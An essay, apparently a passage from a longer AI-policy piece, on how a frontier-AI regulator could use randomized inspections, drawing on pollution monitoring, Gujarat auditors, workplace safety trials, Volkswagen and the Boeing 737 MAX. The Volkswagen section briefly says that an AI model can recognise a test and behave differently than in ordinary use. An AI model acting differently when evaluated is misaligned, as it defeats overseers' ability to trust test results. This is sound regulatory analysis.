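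Delaying the developer's next approval would be easier to carry out, because nobody depends on a model that isn't on sale yet. It also suits neglect that saves time. If a developer gains one week by skipping a test and loses ten weeks when the regulator finds out, it is deterred if it expects to be caught more than 10% of the time. This is true whether a week is worth $5 million or $500 million, so the regulator doesn't need to know the developer's profits.

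### Why regulators inspect at random

Inspections cost money, so a regulator would like to inspect only developers that are neglecting their duties, while developers would like to neglect their duties only when they won't be inspected. Game theorists call this an inspection game. The table gives an example in millions of dollars. A developer gains 50 from neglect, the fine is 1,200, an inspection costs the regulator 2, and undiscovered neglect does 40 of harm to the public. The example assumes that an inspection always finds the neglect in time to prevent the harm.

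| | The regulator inspects | The regulator stays away |
|---|---|---|
| The developer complies | Developer 0, regulator −2 | Developer 0, regulator 0 |
| The developer neglects a measure | Developer −1,150, regulator −2 | Developer 50, regulator −40 |

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the regulator always inspected, the developer would always comply, and the inspections would waste money. If the regulator then stopped inspecting, the developer would start to neglect the measure, and inspections would be worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably. The regulator inspects with a probability p that leaves the developer indifferent between complying and neglecting the measure, so 50 − 1,200p = 0 and p is about 4.2%. The developer neglects the measure with a probability q that leaves the regulator indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so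 40q = 2 and q is 5%.

Strangely, a larger fine doesn't reduce neglect in this game. If the fine doubles, the regulator inspects half as often, but q depends only on the regulator's costs and stays at 5%. The political scientist George Tsebelis pointed this out in 1989. The result doesn't hold if the regulator can commit itself in advance. If it announces that it will inspect 5% of the time and does so even when it expects to find nothing, the developer does best by always complying. A law that sets a minimum number of inspections could make such a commitment believable.

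Announcing how often inspections will happen is useful, but announcing the dates would let developers comply only on those days. Suppose an inspector checks a filter on one day in six. If the developer knows the days, it can leave the filter off for the other five without being caught. If the inspector picks days at random, a developer that turns the filter off for one day has a one-in-six chance of being caught, and one that leaves it off for 30 days has a chance of more than 99%.

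### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Many US sites that measure fine particles in the air operate only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the schedule before the year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution around these sites on monitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Sites that measured every day showed no such gap, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six monitor closed, so weather or chance is unlikely to explain it.

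The average understates the effect in counties close to the legal limit. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had come near the limit, and almost disappeared when the same county had recently had clean air. Polluters seem to have cut back briefly when a bad reading would have had the worst consequences for them. Local governments may have helped, because cities were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less on days when the monitors were running. The penalties for breaking the limit fall on counties, so local officials had a reason to want low readings.

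Daily measurement would have cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 under the EPA's schedule. Across some 600 sites, the schedule saved about $12 million a year. The agency had chosen a regular cycle because random dates would have been more expensive to administer.

The same problem can arise when the people being judged also run the instruments. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether local governments' pollution monitors tended to shut down when those governments had forecast bad air. They examined more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI regulator could use a similar test to check whether gaps in a developer's monitoring logs fall mostly in the weeks before a release, when staff are busiest. Such a pattern would not prove intent, but inspectors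 could use it to decide where to look.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Inspections can't deter anyone if the inspectors' reports are false. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Industrial plants there had to submit a pollution audit every year, but they chose and paid the auditors themselves. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Auditors who charged so little were probably not taking all the measurements.

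The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, the researchers changed the rules:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent a second team, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

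Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were only just below it. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest people.

The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop at the dirtiest plants. Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report. Becker's condition predicts this response, because the penalties stayed the same while the chance of incurring one rose.

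Duflo and colleagues made all the changes together, so they could not say how much each one contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Still, an AI regulator could easily copy two of the changes. It could have a second evaluator repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests, and it could question a price too low to cover the required work. Assigning evaluators to developers at random would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, but only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them specialise in one kind of risk.

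### Random safety inspections at workplaces

California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some companies in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or company survival.

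The regulator randomly picked which companies to inspect, but the researchers had no list of the companies it chose from, so they had to find the comparison group themselves. For this reason, the US Department of Labor's review of the study, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the evidence as moderate.

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that did keep such a list. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces that were entered in a lottery for inspection between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. Among the 80% of chosen workplaces that inspectors visited, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical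 significance (p = 0.07). An inspection cost about $3,400, so if the estimate is right, the government paid about $4,250 for each serious injury prevented.

The larger trial has the stronger design and found the smaller effect, though it covered different workplaces. The two studies suggest that a visit improves safety a little, at low cost. They don't show how much of the improvement came from fear of fines and how much from inspectors pointing out hazards that managers had overlooked. They also don't measure whether the possibility of a visit made uninspected companies more careful, which is what a licensing regulator would most want to know.

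### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Volkswagen is the best-known example of a company that followed the rules only when tested. In the mid-2000s it wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, but its engineers could not meet the American limit on nitrogen oxides, a harmful exhaust gas, without compromising the cars' design or price. They wrote software that detected official tests from cues such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and the length of the drive. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road.

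Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official tests for years. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars in ordinary driving, using portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW was mostly within it. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them in its laboratory.

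The measurements showed that emissions were too high but did not reveal the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars in December 2014. When California tested them again in 2015, emissions were still too high. The state and the EPA then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained why. In August 2015 an employee told a California official about the software, against his managers' instructions. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception two weeks later, and eventually said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

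The company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017. Fines, refunds and settlements worldwide have cost it more than $30 billion, and two of its employees went to prison in the United States.

The threat of a large fine did not deter Volkswagen. American law allowed up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the EPA's first accusation. Even if the deception was worth $1 billion to the company, a 6% chance of paying that fine should have been enough to deter it. The people involved may have thought the chance was lower. They may also never have compared the company's gains with its possible losses, because an engineer who misses a deadline suffers immediately, while the fine comes years later and falls on shareholders. Penalties for individual managers might deter such people better than a larger corporate fine.

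AI regulators can learn from how the methods worked together in this case. An outside measurement exposed the discrepancy, the threat to withhold approval gave the company a reason to stop making excuses, and an employee explained what had happened. A similar discrepancy between tests and ordinary use would be weaker evidence of fraud by an AI developer, because an AI model can recognise a test without being programmed to.

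### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's case is closer to the regime that Salvador modelled on the FAA. He points to American aviation's record of only two deaths in commercial crashes between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the two 737 MAX crashes because they happened abroad. They killed 346 people, 189 off Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than older 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes a faulty reading made it push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

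Boeing had a strong reason to keep MCAS from attracting attention, because airlines wanted a plane that pilots of older 737s could fly without simulator training. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight, where it could move the tail much further. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training. The FAA therefore left MCAS out of its training report, and the manuals for American airlines did not mention it. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

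Another fault on the same plane is a purer case of neglect. The approved design included a warning light that would show when the two nose-angle sensors disagreed. In 2017 Boeing's engineers discovered that the light worked only on planes whose buyers had paid for an optional display, and most had not. The company judged that the fault did not affect safety, scheduled a repair for a later software update and kept delivering planes, with the approval and every test behind it still valid on paper. It told the FAA only after the first crash, more than a year after finding the fault.

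The FAA relied heavily on Boeing to check its own work. About 1,500 Boeing employees carried out certification tasks on the agency's behalf, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised them. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the plane keep flying, expecting a software repair to arrive in time. Regulators grounded the plane only after the second crash.

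Boeing lost far more from the grounding of the 737 MAX than from the fine that followed. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost the company more than $20 billion. The criminal penalty in 2021 was $243.6 million, part of a $2.5 billion settlement that mostly compensated airlines.

Boeing's lapses continued after these losses. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight over Oregon. Investigators found that workers had removed the panel at the factory and put it back without four bolts, and Boeing could not produce a record of the work. The FAA then audited the production line, and Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks, according to the New York Times. In 2025 the agency proposed a fine of about $3.1 million for violations from that period. It had already limited how many 737 MAXs Boeing could build each month, which probably mattered far more to the company.

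A company that had just lost $20 billion surely did not want another accident. But people on the factory floor, under pressure to finish a plane, decided to skip a record or leave out a bolt. A penalty on the company can change what they do only through training, staffing and inspections.

### How far the comparison holds

West Virginia's engineers could measure a car's emissions against a legal limit, and Levine and colleagues could count insurance claims for injuries. But frontier AI licensing would mainly be meant to prevent disasters that have rarely or never happened, so a regulator would struggle to tell whether its inspections were reducing the risk.

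Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance of a serious incident every year, and inspections cut that to 1%. The chance that none of them has one in a decade rises from 13% to 37%. A decade without an incident would therefore be weak evidence that the inspections had worked, and a single incident would be weak evidence that they had failed. The federal workplace trial covered more than 13,000 workplaces, and its result was still uncertain.

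The lesson about timing probably applies best to AI developers, at least for measures they can restore quickly. Cutting pollution across a city requires many factories and drivers to act, but an AI developer controls all of its own safety filters, so the gap between inspected and uninspected days could be much larger than the one Zou found.

Gujarat's results should also apply in part to AI, since an evaluator who depends on a developer for future work has much the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the factory being audited. But the second team in Gujarat could repeat a measurement with standard equipment and expect a similar answer, whereas two good evaluators might get quite different results from the same model. A regulator therefore could not dock an evaluator's pay for every disagreement.

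Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI regulator could inspect each one several times a year and randomize only what it checks. This would make the chance of catching a violation far higher than in most industries, at least for measures that inspectors know how to check.

A regulator could also judge its own work by counting lapses instead of disasters. If 100 random checks of required safeguards found 15 lapses in the first year and four in the second, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the drop. The count would miss lapses in safeguards the regulator didn't require, and developers would learn which safeguards inspectors tended to check, so the regulator would have to keep changing the selection.
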